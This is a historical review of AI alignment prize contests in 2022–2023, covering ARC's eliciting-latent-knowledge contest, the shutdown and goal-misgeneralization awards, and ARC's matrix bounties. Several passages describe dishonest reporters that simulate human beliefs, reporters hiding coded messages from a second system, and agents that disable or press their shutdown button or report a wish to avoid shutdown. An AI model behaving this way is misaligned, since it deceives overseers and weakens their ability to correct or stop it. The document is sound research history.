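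Anyone with the trained network could check its speed, cost and performance on the original task. To check its answers, they had to decide what it means for a network to know something. The authors had no formal definition of this, so they listed signs of knowledge. For example, the question should concern something definite in the world, and some feature of the network's computation should reliably track that thing and help the network reduce its loss. The authors did not claim that knowledge requires all these signs, and they did not know how to test for them in an arbitrary case. They did not expect a formal definition until somebody had solved the problem, and wrote that until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

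The organisers had a reasonable defence for not defining knowledge. They argued that every strategy so far had failed so obviously that no definition was needed to see it, and that if researchers ever had to argue about whether a system really knew something, that would be a sign of progress. This works well for colleagues who meet every day and can argue a case through, but less well for a stranger deciding whether to spend a month on an entry, who needs to know in advance how someone will settle a disagreement.

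In the contest, ARC wrote the list of counterexamples, played the breaker, and decided whether a counterexample was new. Its eventual goal was a strategy for which it could think of no counterexample, but even that depended on how hard and how well somebody had looked. So ELK was only partly a formal problem. An outsider could learn the rules and often see why a strategy failed, but could not show that one had succeeded without ARC's agreement.

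Solving ELK might also not be enough. *Is ELK enough?*, presenting joint work with Alex Flint, Rob Miles and John Wentworth (who later co-sponsored the natural latents bounties), argues that even a direct translator could report that the diamond is in the vault regardless of where it is, although the plan contains all the information needed to find it. This could happen, for instance, if the predictor stopped tracking the diamond once the footage no longer depended on it. ELK only requires a system to report what it knows, so a reporter could fully meet ARC's requirement even if the robber had stolen the diamond.

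## The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge: entries, winners and new ideas

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals, nearly five times as many as the AI Alignment Prize received in its busiest round. ARC awarded $274,000, more than four times what the earlier prize paid in all its rounds. The largest award for a single proposal was $20,000. No proposal solved the problem or won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for the most promising new ideas.

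### Entries and money

ARC first judged the proposals it received before 14 January. It counted 30, from 25 people, and awarded $70,000. Sam Marks won $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and an entrant listed only as P won $10,000 each. Maria Shakhova won $5,000, and Hilton shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. ARC announced eight winners, but its list includes only seven people because Hilton appears twice. ARC would also have paid Karnofsky $15,000 if he had not sat on its board.

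In total, ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The average prize was about $7,800, near the bottom of the range ARC had advertised. A little over a quarter of all proposals received a prize or an honourable mention.

Early entrants did better than late ones. If the final total includes the first awards, as ARC's wording suggests, the first 30 proposals earned an average of about $2,300 and the other 167 about $1,200. The strongest entrants may have been the quickest. Late entrants may also have faced a longer list of counterexamples, since ARC could add to it during the contest. ARC also admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves.

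### Making honesty useful

ARC grouped about 90% of the proposals by the counterexample that defeated them. The entrants were all looking for a way to train the honest direct translator rather than the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

Since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, and the translator does not, some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a simulator can use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the worlds that a person would think consistent with the footage, and describe that world. Its answers then vary a great deal without revealing what happened. ARC had already listed this trick, so it gave the best of these proposals honourable mentions.

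The largest group tried to reward only variation that carries information. These entrants added a second AI system that must use the reporter's answers for a task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter gets more reward when the second system does better. In their *ELK contest submission*, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar instead made the model rely on the reporter's output for its own predictions. A reporter that simulates a person discards more of what the model has inferred, so the predictions should get worse.

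ARC's first reply was that the reporter could pass information to the second system in code. It could phrase the same answer in different ways, or answer arbitrarily wherever people are unsure, with each choice standing for something the second system needs to know. ARC thought a reporter could practically always do this, so a proposal that failed for this reason earned only an honourable mention.

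The prizewinners had found ways to make such codes harder. Many allowed only a small set of possible answers and required the answers to be consistent with one another. In response, ARC imagined a reporter that hides its message in facts that nothing else depends on, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The developers could avoid questions unrelated to the vault. But whenever people suspect tampering, the footage leaves many relevant details uncertain, including whether any occurred, and the reporter could use those instead. ARC was not sure that a reporter could always do this with a reasonable amount of computation, so it counted the claim that one could as a new pessimistic assumption and paid the entrants whose proposals had made the assumption necessary.

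### A screen in front of the camera

Marks was the only prizewinner ARC listed for an approach based on continuity. In one scenario, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in its place. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and happens entirely between two frames, so a person watching sees nothing wrong.

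The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, since almost the same thing happened in both. The simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine attempts and a safe diamond in the tenth. The developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

To do that, they need a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the change in the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as a set of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the set but may reverse the facts, so an honest reporter's answers would change more than a simulator's. The developers could try to train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but ARC doubted that a smooth representation always exists. It added that small changes can have large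 effects in the world itself. For example, a small change in a ball's momentum can lead to a very different position a few seconds later. ARC noted that earlier researchers had discussed a similar intuition, and said it had not found a definition of continuity that favoured the honest reporter.

### Where the reporter looks

Hilton, Shakhova and several others based their proposals on which parts of the predictor each reporter needs to read. The simulator needs the predicted footage, while the translator needs the intermediate results that produced it, such as the predictor's estimate of where the diamond is. ARC's report had already considered penalising a reporter for reading late parts of the computation, and the entrants offered variations on this.

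Some proposals would let the reporter choose what to read for each question and penalise it for every item. ARC replied that working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer items than finding out what is true, and in those cases the penalty favours the simulator. Other proposals would fix in advance which items the reporter may read for each question. But a predictor might store facts in the order it infers them, and then nobody could say beforehand where it would store the diamond's location.

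Another proposal was to train many reporters, each on a random sample of the predictor's state, and hope that some samples would be enough for translation but not for simulation. This fails if simulation needs much less information than translation, because nearly every sample large enough for translation will also be large enough for simulation.

ARC found this group of proposals awkward to judge. Its objection to letting the reporter choose had the same structure as one in its own report but was not technically identical, so it was unclear whether it counted as a new counterexample. ARC did not have to settle the question, because most of the proposals had extra elements that required a more complicated answer.

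### Smaller groups

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and also P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The compressed state would hold enough information to answer questions but too little to reconstruct the footage, and so too little to compute what a person would believe. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that computes what a person would believe and stores only that. The most obvious way to do this would involve going through every possible world. ARC was unsure that any compressor could do it efficiently, and conceded that the approach did seem to make dishonest reporting harder.

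Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed training a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors. With a very simple predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. If each new predictor differs only slightly from the last, adjusting an honest reporter should always be easier than replacing it with a simulator. ARC linked this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

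Its counterexample uses the Game of Life again. A predictor that has tracked individual cells also begins to track moving objects, at first giving the new method little weight. Even this slight use means the reporter needs a second translator. If a simulator of a person is simpler than that translator, training will add the simulator instead, and the finished reporter will be honest about what the predictor learned by tracking cells but dishonest about what it learned by tracking objects.

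Abram Demski suggested testing the reporter by altering the predictor's state. The developers would find the smallest change that makes the reporter answer one question differently, rerun the later steps of the computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. ARC described a reporter that would pass this test by watching one fixed spot in the computation. If that spot looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message about which answer the developers want to change, and simulates a person reasoning about that imaginary case.

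### An entry ARC had misfiled

One entrant wrote after the results that ARC had never answered his or her fifth proposal. It reversed the usual direction. A model would learn to generate the predictor's internal state, z, from a question Q and an answer A. To answer a new question, the developers would look at the actual state and choose the answer A that gives the largest value of

P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

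The first factor is how likely the answer is before anyone looks at the state, and the second is how likely the state is if the answer is right. The entrant argued that going from "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond takes less computation than working out every situation in which a person would answer "diamond", so a penalty on computation should favour the honest model.

An ARC researcher replied that ARC had grouped the proposal with those that train the reporter to be useful to a second system. The entrant answered that hidden codes were no threat, because the model learns to match the true distribution of states, and a code would make the match worse. After several more messages, the researcher realised they had confused the proposal with another by the same person. The researcher agreed that this one looked more promising than the proposals that hidden codes defeat,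 and sketched a counterexample. The model might generate the state piece by piece, assuming at first that the person's answer is right. Once the pieces show hidden tampering, the most likely explanation is that the person made a mistake, so the model stops relying on the answer. The entrant objected but later withdrew the objection.

The discussion happened only because the entrant pressed the point in public. ARC acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgements and no doubt plenty of mistakes, which it had no time to correct. It also warned that many interesting ideas had not met its condition for a prize, so not winning was little indication of a proposal's value.

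### Who won

ARC published the winners' names without affiliations, and some names are missing. Its list of winners by group covers 29 entries, two of them Karnofsky's. It leaves out Viteri and Mandel, and ARC admitted that it had been inconsistent about listing people who won more than once. With those two added and Karnofsky left out, at least 33 people won or shared a prize.

Some of them had been paid for alignment ideas before. Demski and John Maxwell had each won money from the AI Alignment Prize, and ARC had paid Maxwell and Kumar for proposals just before the contest. Kumar and his co-authors also got advice from Rohin Shah, and Christiano had already discussed Shah's ideas about ELK in public.

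In a comment on ARC's first-round announcement, David Dalrymple explained that he had given Viteri credit for part of the prize that ARC paid Dalrymple before the contest. He estimated that without an earlier comment by Viteri, he would have been about half as likely to have his idea. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over all the orders in which they could have joined. If the joint result counts as one, Dalrymple alone would produce a half and Viteri alone nothing, so Viteri's share is a quarter. Dalrymple believed that ARC had moved 25% of the prize to Viteri.

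Hilton later worked at ARC. The contest was meant partly to find recruits, so this counts as a success, though ARC might have hired him anyway.

Clear cases of newcomers are harder to find. One commenter on ARC's contest rules was surprised to have received an award after about a month on LessWrong, and said it made them want to try harder. The rules also announced payments ARC had made to four people before the contest, so the commenter was probably one of them. A month on LessWrong suggests a newcomer but does not prove it, since someone can work on alignment for years without joining.

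The contest also reached people who won nothing. One entrant, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, invited a friend there to work on ELK. The friend stayed to learn technical safety research and later became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic. The entrant thought this had greatly sped up the friend's progress but could not say whether it would have happened anyway. The entrant also guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly 500, had engaged with ELK. Another unsuccessful entrant reported pursuing many ideas that led nowhere but learning a few basics of modern machine learning. The contest seems to have achieved its second aim, teaching people how ARC thinks, fairly well, although these accounts may be unrepresentative because people who gave up early had less reason to write about it.

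### How many ideas were new

ARC wrote that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but did not say how many or which ones. It also wrote that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that the proposals were more similar than it had expected. Its comments on the groups of proposals give a rough idea of what it already knew.

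| Group | Prize entries listed | Earlier version that ARC mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to a second AI | 16 | None |
| Limit which parts of the predictor it reads | 6 | A related penalty in ARC's own report |
| Train a series of reporters | 3 | A common hope among machine learning researchers |
| Compress the predictor's state | 2 | None |
| Require continuity | 1 | A similar intuition in earlier published work |
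| Test it by altering the predictor's state | 1 | The underlying intuition, in ARC's own report |

So at most two of the six approaches could have been new as a whole, and ARC may have considered even those without mentioning it. The new material was probably in the details, such as a way of blocking hidden codes or an unexpected counterexample. "Several" suggests three to ten of these, but there could be more if ARC counted only the ones it remembered. No entry won close to $50,000, which also suggests that the contest produced no major strategy that ARC had missed.

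The count is even lower if it includes only proposals that were later used, since no winning proposal can be clearly identified as the source of ARC's later research. The true number may be higher, because ARC learned from 197 proposals how people approach the problem, and researchers who drop an idea after reading a failed version of it seldom record why.

The contest itself may be partly why the proposals were so similar. ARC's advice had steered everyone towards penalties that depend on the structure of the network. In Berkeley, people attended weekend retreats on ELK and discussed their strategies over lunch and dinner. The entrant who had moved there valued this shared culture but sympathised with the worry that it had reduced independent thinking. ARC paid for about fifteen versions of the idea of a useful reporter. The fact that so many people found the same idea is some evidence that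 it is the natural next step, and it gave ARC a reason to think it had not overlooked anything obvious.

### What entrants objected to

The entrant throwaway8238 raised the most basic objection, that nobody could win. throwaway8238 started from ARC's own premise that many different reporters fit the training labels equally well, and concluded that researchers can make progress only by assuming something about how the AI system is built.

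To support this, throwaway8238 went through ARC's groups one by one and argued that the more promising ones, such as continuity and altering the predictor's state, work only if the predictor has a particular kind of structure. ARC's counterexamples largely support this. They often describe a predictor that stores its knowledge in some less convenient way, and an entrant who may not assume anything about the predictor cannot rule this out. The problem may still be solvable, because a penalty might exist that works for every structure, but entrants had good reason to find the game discouraging.

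Mark Xu of ARC replied to a similar complaint that ARC did not intend to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason no solution was possible. A commenter responded that this was a mistake that ruled out the most promising approaches. The Berkeley entrant likewise thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster than to reject each one over a single conceivable failure.

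A dispute about cryptography shows how much depended on this rule. Some entrants wanted to detect a simulator by looking for a model of human judgement inside it. ARC replied that a reporter could scramble its workings, and that many people think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that others can do nothing with it except run it. One entrant objected that known methods take an absurd amount of computation. In 2017, researchers needed 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes to scramble a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true. A scrambled simulator would surely not be simpler than an honest translator.

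ARC answered that scrambling should multiply the computation required by a fixed factor for a given level of security, while the breaker may make the gap between simulator and translator as large as it likes. ARC also said that much cruder scrambling would defeat the actual proposals. The entrant accepted that this was enough under the contest's rules, but still expected detection to work in practice, because training can adapt one network to read what another has written. They disagreed mainly about whether a case that nobody expects to meet should count against a proposal.

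Others complained about the terms and the writing. ARC had originally planned to accept entries until the end of January, or to stop sooner if it received too many. One reader said this made them more hesitant to start, since they might finish after the contest had closed. ARC eventually took entries until the middle of February. The Berkeley entrant found the report long and dense, and said it explained too little about where ELK fits into alignment as a whole. People kept asking whether ELK was the entire problem, or how the developers were supposed to have built such a capable predictor safely. Christiano answered some of these questions months later, in comments elsewhere.

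Many entrants also heard little about why they had lost. throwaway8238 advised them not to read much into this, because ARC had handled hundreds of submissions.

### ELK after the contest

When the results came out, a commenter asked ARC whether it now thought ELK was impossible. Xu replied that after about nine months of work ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick as a solution, but had not met any fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a solution to the whole problem at perhaps one in three. Christiano had earlier given about 50% that a worst-case solution exists, though they may not have been estimating quite the same thing.

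In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on an open problem that ARC described as central to its approach to ELK. To presume independence is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them, and ARC wanted precise rules for estimates that rest on this presumption. This was a considerable change of method, from looking for ways to break training strategies to working on a mathematical question much less directly tied to the vault example. ARC's two matrix questions of 2023 grew out of this work.

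In 2023, a reader looking back on the contest knew of no prizewinning proposal that ARC had considered both new and very promising, and was interested to see what ARC itself had produced by continuing to work on the problem.

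## The 2022–2023 contest on goal misgeneralization and the shutdown problem

In late 2022 Wasil and Jimenez opened the AI Alignment Awards, a contest on two problems, goal misgeneralization and the shutdown problem. It drew 118 entries, compared with 197 for ARC's contest earlier that year. The organisers took each problem from an existing paper, and the judges included the papers' first authors, Lauro Langosco and Nate Soares.

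### A system that learns the wrong goal

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable but pursues the wrong goal, comes from the 2021 paper by Langosco and colleagues. They trained a program to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

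The goals "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the goal the designers intended. ELK entrants had faced a similar difficulty with two reporters that gave the same answers to every training question.

Entrants could propose ways to prevent or detect goal misgeneralization, ways to tell when it is likely, or new examples of it. The organisers suggested, for instance, training an agent to care only about its next ten steps and seeing whether it learned to plan further ahead.

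### An agent that leaves the button alone

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares of MIRI and three co-authors, introduced the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does nothing to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well.

An agent that maximises expected utility might get 10 units for finishing its job and none for shutting down early. If there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button, the agent expects 5 units. Disabling the button raises this to 10, so the agent will disable it if doing so uses up less than 5 units. The designers could make shutting down worth 12 units, but then the agent will press the button itself. Making it worth exactly 10 removes both incentives, but one of them returns if the job turns out to be worth 8 or 11.

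Soares and colleagues therefore studied a payment that adjusts itself. When someone presses the button, the agent receives the value of shutting down plus a compensation θ:

θ = (expected value of the job if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutting down if someone presses)

For any action, the agent now expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. But that total is the expected value of the job if nobody presses, and the agent chooses its actions by that value alone. If the wire to the button has come loose and repairing it would lower that value from 10 units to 9, the agent leaves the button broken. The 2015 paper concluded that an agent of this design has no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour.

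The condition "if nobody presses" creates another problem. If the job is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, the agent expects 6. But it could arrange for someone to press the button whenever the job turns out to be worth 2. The job would then be worth 10 whenever nobody presses, so the agent's total would rise from 6 to 10 although the job has not improved. Researchers call this *managing the news*.

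In the comments on AI Alignment Awards' announcement, a researcher with several papers on corrigibility blamed the failure of the 2015 design on this use of a conditional probability. The researcher thought the formula should instead use a counterfactual, the value the job would have if something intervened to stop the press. In the example, that value is 6 whatever the agent arranges. The researcher also pointed out that the 2015 paper proves only that one approach fails. They considered the technical problem mostly solved and thought it would be harder to get companies to use the solutions.

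Another commenter doubted this, because a utility function that works in a formally specified toy world may not help much if nobody knows how to train a real system to have it. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as solving the problem, which the contest left open.

### Terms and judges

AI Alignment Awards advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. Anyone could enter, and the organisers encouraged entries from people already working on alignment. They first asked for entries of 500 words and planned to invite longer versions of promising ones, so that entrants could get feedback before spending a long time on proofs or experiments. They later moved the deadline from 1 March to 1 May 2023.

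One commenter found that the official rules differed from the website on the deadline, the word limit and the number of entries allowed. The organisers said they had posted an old version by mistake and replaced it. The old version gave a quarter of the marks for understanding a core problem, half for explaining how the proposal addressed it or otherwise advanced the field, and a quarter for explaining the proposal's limitations. If the final criteria were similar, an entrant could score well with an idea that did not work. Five of the seven winning abstracts list weaknesses in their own proposals.

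Thomas Larsen, Langosco, David Udell and Peter Barnett judged the first round. Soares, Richard Ngo of OpenAI and John Wentworth judged the second.

Several readers were worried by the panel announced at the start, which consisted of Langosco and the three second-round judges. One of them skimmed the four judges' publication records and found only one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference. This reader thought the panel would give outsiders the impression that the alignment community had plenty of money but could not interest one senior machine learning researcher. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, agreed that established researchers might find the arrangement suspicious. The organisers replied that they were not mainly trying to reach established researchers, and that few people had thought as much about the two problems as the judges had.

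The corrigibility researcher associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, and worried about how the panel would treat more modest proposals. They volunteered to join the panel, and the organisers asked for an email, but the researcher is not on the final list of judges.

### The prizes

AI Alignment Awards announced the results in July 2023.

| Problem | Winner | Prize | Main contribution | Judge who commented |
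|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Agents with incomplete preferences | Soares |
| Shutdown | Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | An impossibility proof | Soares |
| Shutdown | Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | $6,000 | Tests of language models written by language models | Ngo |
| Shutdown | Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | Making shutdown useful to the agent | Ngo |
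| Goal misgeneralization | Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | A framework for how training instils goals | Wentworth |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | Simplified explanations of an agent's computation | Ngo |
| Goal misgeneralization | Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | Predicting preferences from the structure of values | Wentworth |

The seven final prizes totalled $61,000. The organisers reported five honourable mentions of $1,000 each but listed six names, so the overall total was $66,000 or $67,000. About one entry in ten won something. The largest prize was less than a sixth of the advertised maximum, which the organisers had reserved for exceptional work. Open Philanthropy records a grant of $75,000 for the shutdown contest alone, more than both contests paid in prizes.

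### Thornley and incomplete preferences

The theorems in the 2015 paper covered agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley began with two more general theorems, which apply to agents that satisfy weaker conditions. Roughly, they imply that the more useful such an agent is, the more situations there are in which it tries to press the button or prevent it from being pressed. An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions, so Thornley went through them, asking whether designers could build an agent that violates each one and whether doing so would help.

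Thornley chose *completeness*, the condition that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between becoming a poet and becoming an accountant may still be unable to choose if the accountant's salary rises by a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

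Suppose an agent collects coins until it shuts down, on Monday or on Tuesday. Thornley wants it to have no preference between any Monday outcome and any Tuesday outcome, so that it will not give up coins to change the day. But it should still prefer 4 coins on Monday to 3 coins on Monday, or it will be useless. Ordinary indifference cannot meet both conditions, because an agent that was indifferent between 4 coins on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, and between 3 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, would have to be indifferent between 4 and 3 on Monday. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that does not have this implication.

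Thornley proposed training such an agent by putting it in the same environment many times and rewarding it for balancing its choices between earlier and later shutdown. He added principles for choosing between gambles, and argued that the resulting agents would neither resist shutdown nor seek it, and would continue to behave this way.

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that they may lead an agent to make trades that leave it worse off. It could exchange 4 coins on Monday for 10 on Tuesday, since it prefers neither, and then exchange those for 3 coins on Monday. Thornley had answered this objection before the contest closed, in his essay *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). The agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down.

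Soares praised Thornley for splitting the problem into finer assumptions and arguing coherently about which of them designers could weaken. He wanted a much more condensed text, with far more on the consequences of violating the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, which include completeness, they amount to maximising expected utility. Thornley doubted that training could give an agent a general enough preference against managing the news, or that the agent would keep its preferential gaps as it became more capable.

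Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and wrote the 2023 essay while on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that was paying philosophers to work on AI risk. This probably makes him an insider by the definition used here, though he trained in another discipline. His idea also passes the test of later use, because he and several colleagues tested a version of the training method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents in small grid worlds, reducing the reward when an agent kept choosing the same shutdown time. The agents learned to vary the time and still collected coins effectively. This suggests the training can work in principle, but the agents were far too simple to resist shutdown in the ways that worried Thornley.

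### Snyder's circle

Snyder proved that no agent can satisfy two reasonable-looking conditions without having circular preferences. Under the *sane pure bets condition*, if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. Under the *weak indifference condition*, the agent should prefer an action that does better both if shutdown occurs and if it doesn't, even if the two actions differ in how likely they make shutdown, because an agent that is indifferent to shutdown will not give up utility to change its probability.

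Snyder's proof uses a choice between four actions. Numbers such as these produce the conflict:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

By the first condition, the agent prefers A to B and C to D. By the second, it prefers B to C, because 1 is more than 0 and 11 is more than 10, and D to A for the same reason. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever action the agent takes, it prefers another. The expected utilities depend heavily on the chance of shutdown, which the agent must ignore under the second condition. Snyder showed that similar cases exist for all nontrivial utility functions.

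Soares expected the result to help in analysing proposals, because one can ask which condition each proposal gives up and why. The 2015 compensation design gives up the first. It ranks actions by their value if nobody presses the button, so it puts B above A. Thornley's agent also seems to give up the first condition, but in a different way. A is better in one case and B in the other, so the agent may have no preference between them. Snyder's argument does not show that the shutdown problem is unsolvable, and Snyder did not claim it does.

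AI Alignment Awards gave no affiliations for its winners, and Snyder may have been a newcomer. An impossibility proof suits a newcomer because a judge can check it without knowing anything about who wrote it.

### Two entries on the source of goals

Ruthenis won the largest prize for goal misgeneralization with an account of why training so often gives a system the wrong goal. Evolution selected people for how many descendants they had, but it gave them love for their children, which usually leads to descendants. Ruthenis calls such a substitute an *upstream correlate*. Which substitutes a system learns depends on what it has already learned, so a researcher would have to predict the process step by step. Ruthenis offered a mathematical framework for upstream correlates and suggested how to extend it to cover the effect of earlier learning. A complete version might show developers how to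 arrange training so that a system learns the goals they want.

AI Alignment Awards also published two objections from Ruthenis. The first is that small random events during training may affect the outcome too much for anyone to predict it. The second is that even a perfect method would control only the system's basic urges, which the system might later revise by reflecting on its values, as people do. Wentworth did not find the proposal particularly promising, but he praised Ruthenis's grasp of upstream correlates, a part of the problem he thought most people understand less well. Ruthenis used the vocabulary of alignment research and so was clearly familiar with the field, whether or not anyone was paying for the work.

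De Font-Reaulx approached the same problem by asking how people predict what others want. A very capable AI system could bring about so many outcomes that nobody could tell it how good each one is. It would have to predict most human preferences from limited information, and wrong predictions could be catastrophic. But people predict each other's preferences all the time, even about things nobody has considered before. De Font-Reaulx argues that they can do this because values form a hierarchy, in which we want one thing because we believe it leads to another. If you know that a friend wants to arrive at work on time, you can guess what they would think of a new railway timetable. A system that learned this structure could make similar predictions, but one that only collected more examples of preferences could never collect enough.

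Wentworth called this "an interesting and novel-to-me idea" and compared it to the way a Bayes net represents a probability distribution more usefully than a flat list of probabilities. His is the only published judge's comment on a winner that explicitly calls an idea new, yet the entry won the smallest of the seven final prizes, probably because, as he noted, the paper developed the idea very little technically. A LessWrong reader then pointed out that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham had tried to build something similar, so the idea may not have been new. De Font-Reaulx acknowledged that the work still needed more connection to existing alignment research, which suggests, but does not prove, that the author came from outside the field.

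### The other three winners

Perez and colleagues entered a paper in which language models write the tests for language models. They generated 154 sets of questions and found that larger models more often repeat a user's opinion back to them. They also found that training with human ratings of a model's answers made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Ngo thought the tests were limited but welcomed a start on automating them. The paper was public in December 2022, within weeks of the contest's announcement, so the prize cannot have prompted the research. Open Philanthropy gave the Fund for Alignment Research $463,693 for research Perez led on misalignment in language models, following earlier support in October 2021. Because he had advised the contest, the organisers split the money among his three co-authors.

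Nelson suggested giving an agent a reason to want shutdown. An agent that is unsure of its true objective may expect people to correct its beliefs while it is off, and the corrected agent to do better. This incentive disappears if the agent is certain of its objective. Ngo noted that the plan would probably require a way to discover what a powerful model believes, which is close to what ARC had asked for in the ELK contest.

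De Sousa's entry was also close to ARC's work. It would replace an agent's full computation with a series of simpler ones, the last small enough to check completely. Each small part of one version must match its counterpart in the next, so that checking the last version gives information about the original agent. The agent would be trained together with this series, which serves as an explanation of it. Ngo called the entry rough but thought some of its ideas could be promising, and de Sousa conceded that ordinary training methods might not solve the optimisation problem it creates.

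After the results came out, a researcher questioned whether the shutdown contest had targeted the right property. They were about to present *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms*, which argues that corrigibility is not quite what is needed to guarantee safety and proposes *shutdown instructability* instead. This requires that the agent obey an instruction to shut down, that people stay alert enough to give one when they are in danger, and that the agent behave cautiously.

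### A $50,000 prize with one entry

Kosoy, who had won money from the AI Alignment Prize for explaining her learning-theoretic agenda, offered her own prize for work on it. ALTER, the Israeli nonprofit that funded the prize, announced it in September 2022, more than a year before the deadline. Several of the topics concerned *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how an agent should learn and act when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Another topic was how an agent should learn when some mistakes are irreversible.

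The test was much more precise than the one AI Alignment Awards used. An entry had to contain a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties, and the announcement gave existing results as examples. ALTER named four judges, Adam Shimi, Alexander Appel, Daniel Filan and Kosoy, who would each give a finalist up to 4 points. A finalist needed at least 12 of the 16 possible points to receive the money.

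Kosoy received exactly one submission, which did not merit the prize.

The sum was about three times what Thornley won, but entrants first had to master a difficult theory that few people had studied. One reader was excited by the announcement but felt far from able to contribute. Kosoy offered the prize mainly to find and hire researchers who could work with little guidance, which was part of the reason she promised no mentoring.

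ALTER reported at the end of 2023 that well over 100 people had replied to a call for anyone interested in mathematical alignment, so interest in the subject was not the obstacle, though replying takes far less effort than proving a theorem. Kosoy had by then begun to doubt that researchers could manage with so little help. In mid-2023, ALTER (2023) reported that its first hire for the agenda had been less successful than hoped and that Kosoy planned to give future researchers more guidance. A separate programme that ALTER supported hired Gergely Szucs to work on the agenda.

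## The 2023 bounties on two matrix completion problems

In May 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two mathematical questions, each stated in a sentence or two with no mention of AI. An answer would be an algorithm or a theorem that other specialists could check, unlike a proposal in the ELK contest.

### Filling in a grid

Both questions concern a *matrix*, here an n-by-n grid of numbers, and the solver knows only m of its entries. The grid is symmetric, so the entry in row 2, column 5 equals the one in row 5, column 2. A *completion* is any way of filling in the missing entries.

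The solver wants a completion that is *positive semidefinite*. Suppose each of the n rows of a grid M has a weight, and each column has the same weight as the matching row. Multiplying every entry by its row's weight and its column's weight, then adding up the results, gives a total written vᵀMv, where v is the list of weights. M is positive semidefinite if this total is never negative, whatever the weights. Equivalently, M has no negative *eigenvalues*. An eigenvalue is the factor by which M scales a list of numbers whose proportions it leaves unchanged.

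Tables of covariances always pass this test. The *covariance* of two quantities measures how much they rise and fall together. A quantity's covariance with itself is its *variance*, which measures how much it varies and cannot be negative. When M is a table of covariances, vᵀMv is the variance of the sum of the quantities weighted by the entries of v, so it cannot be negative either. A grid that fails the test therefore cannot be the covariance table of any set of quantities.

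*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives a small example with three quantities, X, Y and Z, each with variance 1. The covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, but nobody has worked out the covariance c of X and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9 | c |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Z | c | 0.9 | 1 |

With weights of 1, −2 and 1, the total is

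1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2c = 2c − 1.2

so c must be at least 0.6. Other weights narrow the range a little more. Since c must also lie between −1 and 1, the exact condition is that the grid's determinant is not negative, which works out as

(1 − c)(c − 0.62) ≥ 0

The completion is therefore positive semidefinite only if c is between 0.62 and 1. If we picture each quantity as an arrow of length 1, each covariance is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees. X and Z are each 26 degrees from Y, so they are at most 52 degrees apart, and the cosine of 52 degrees is about 0.62.

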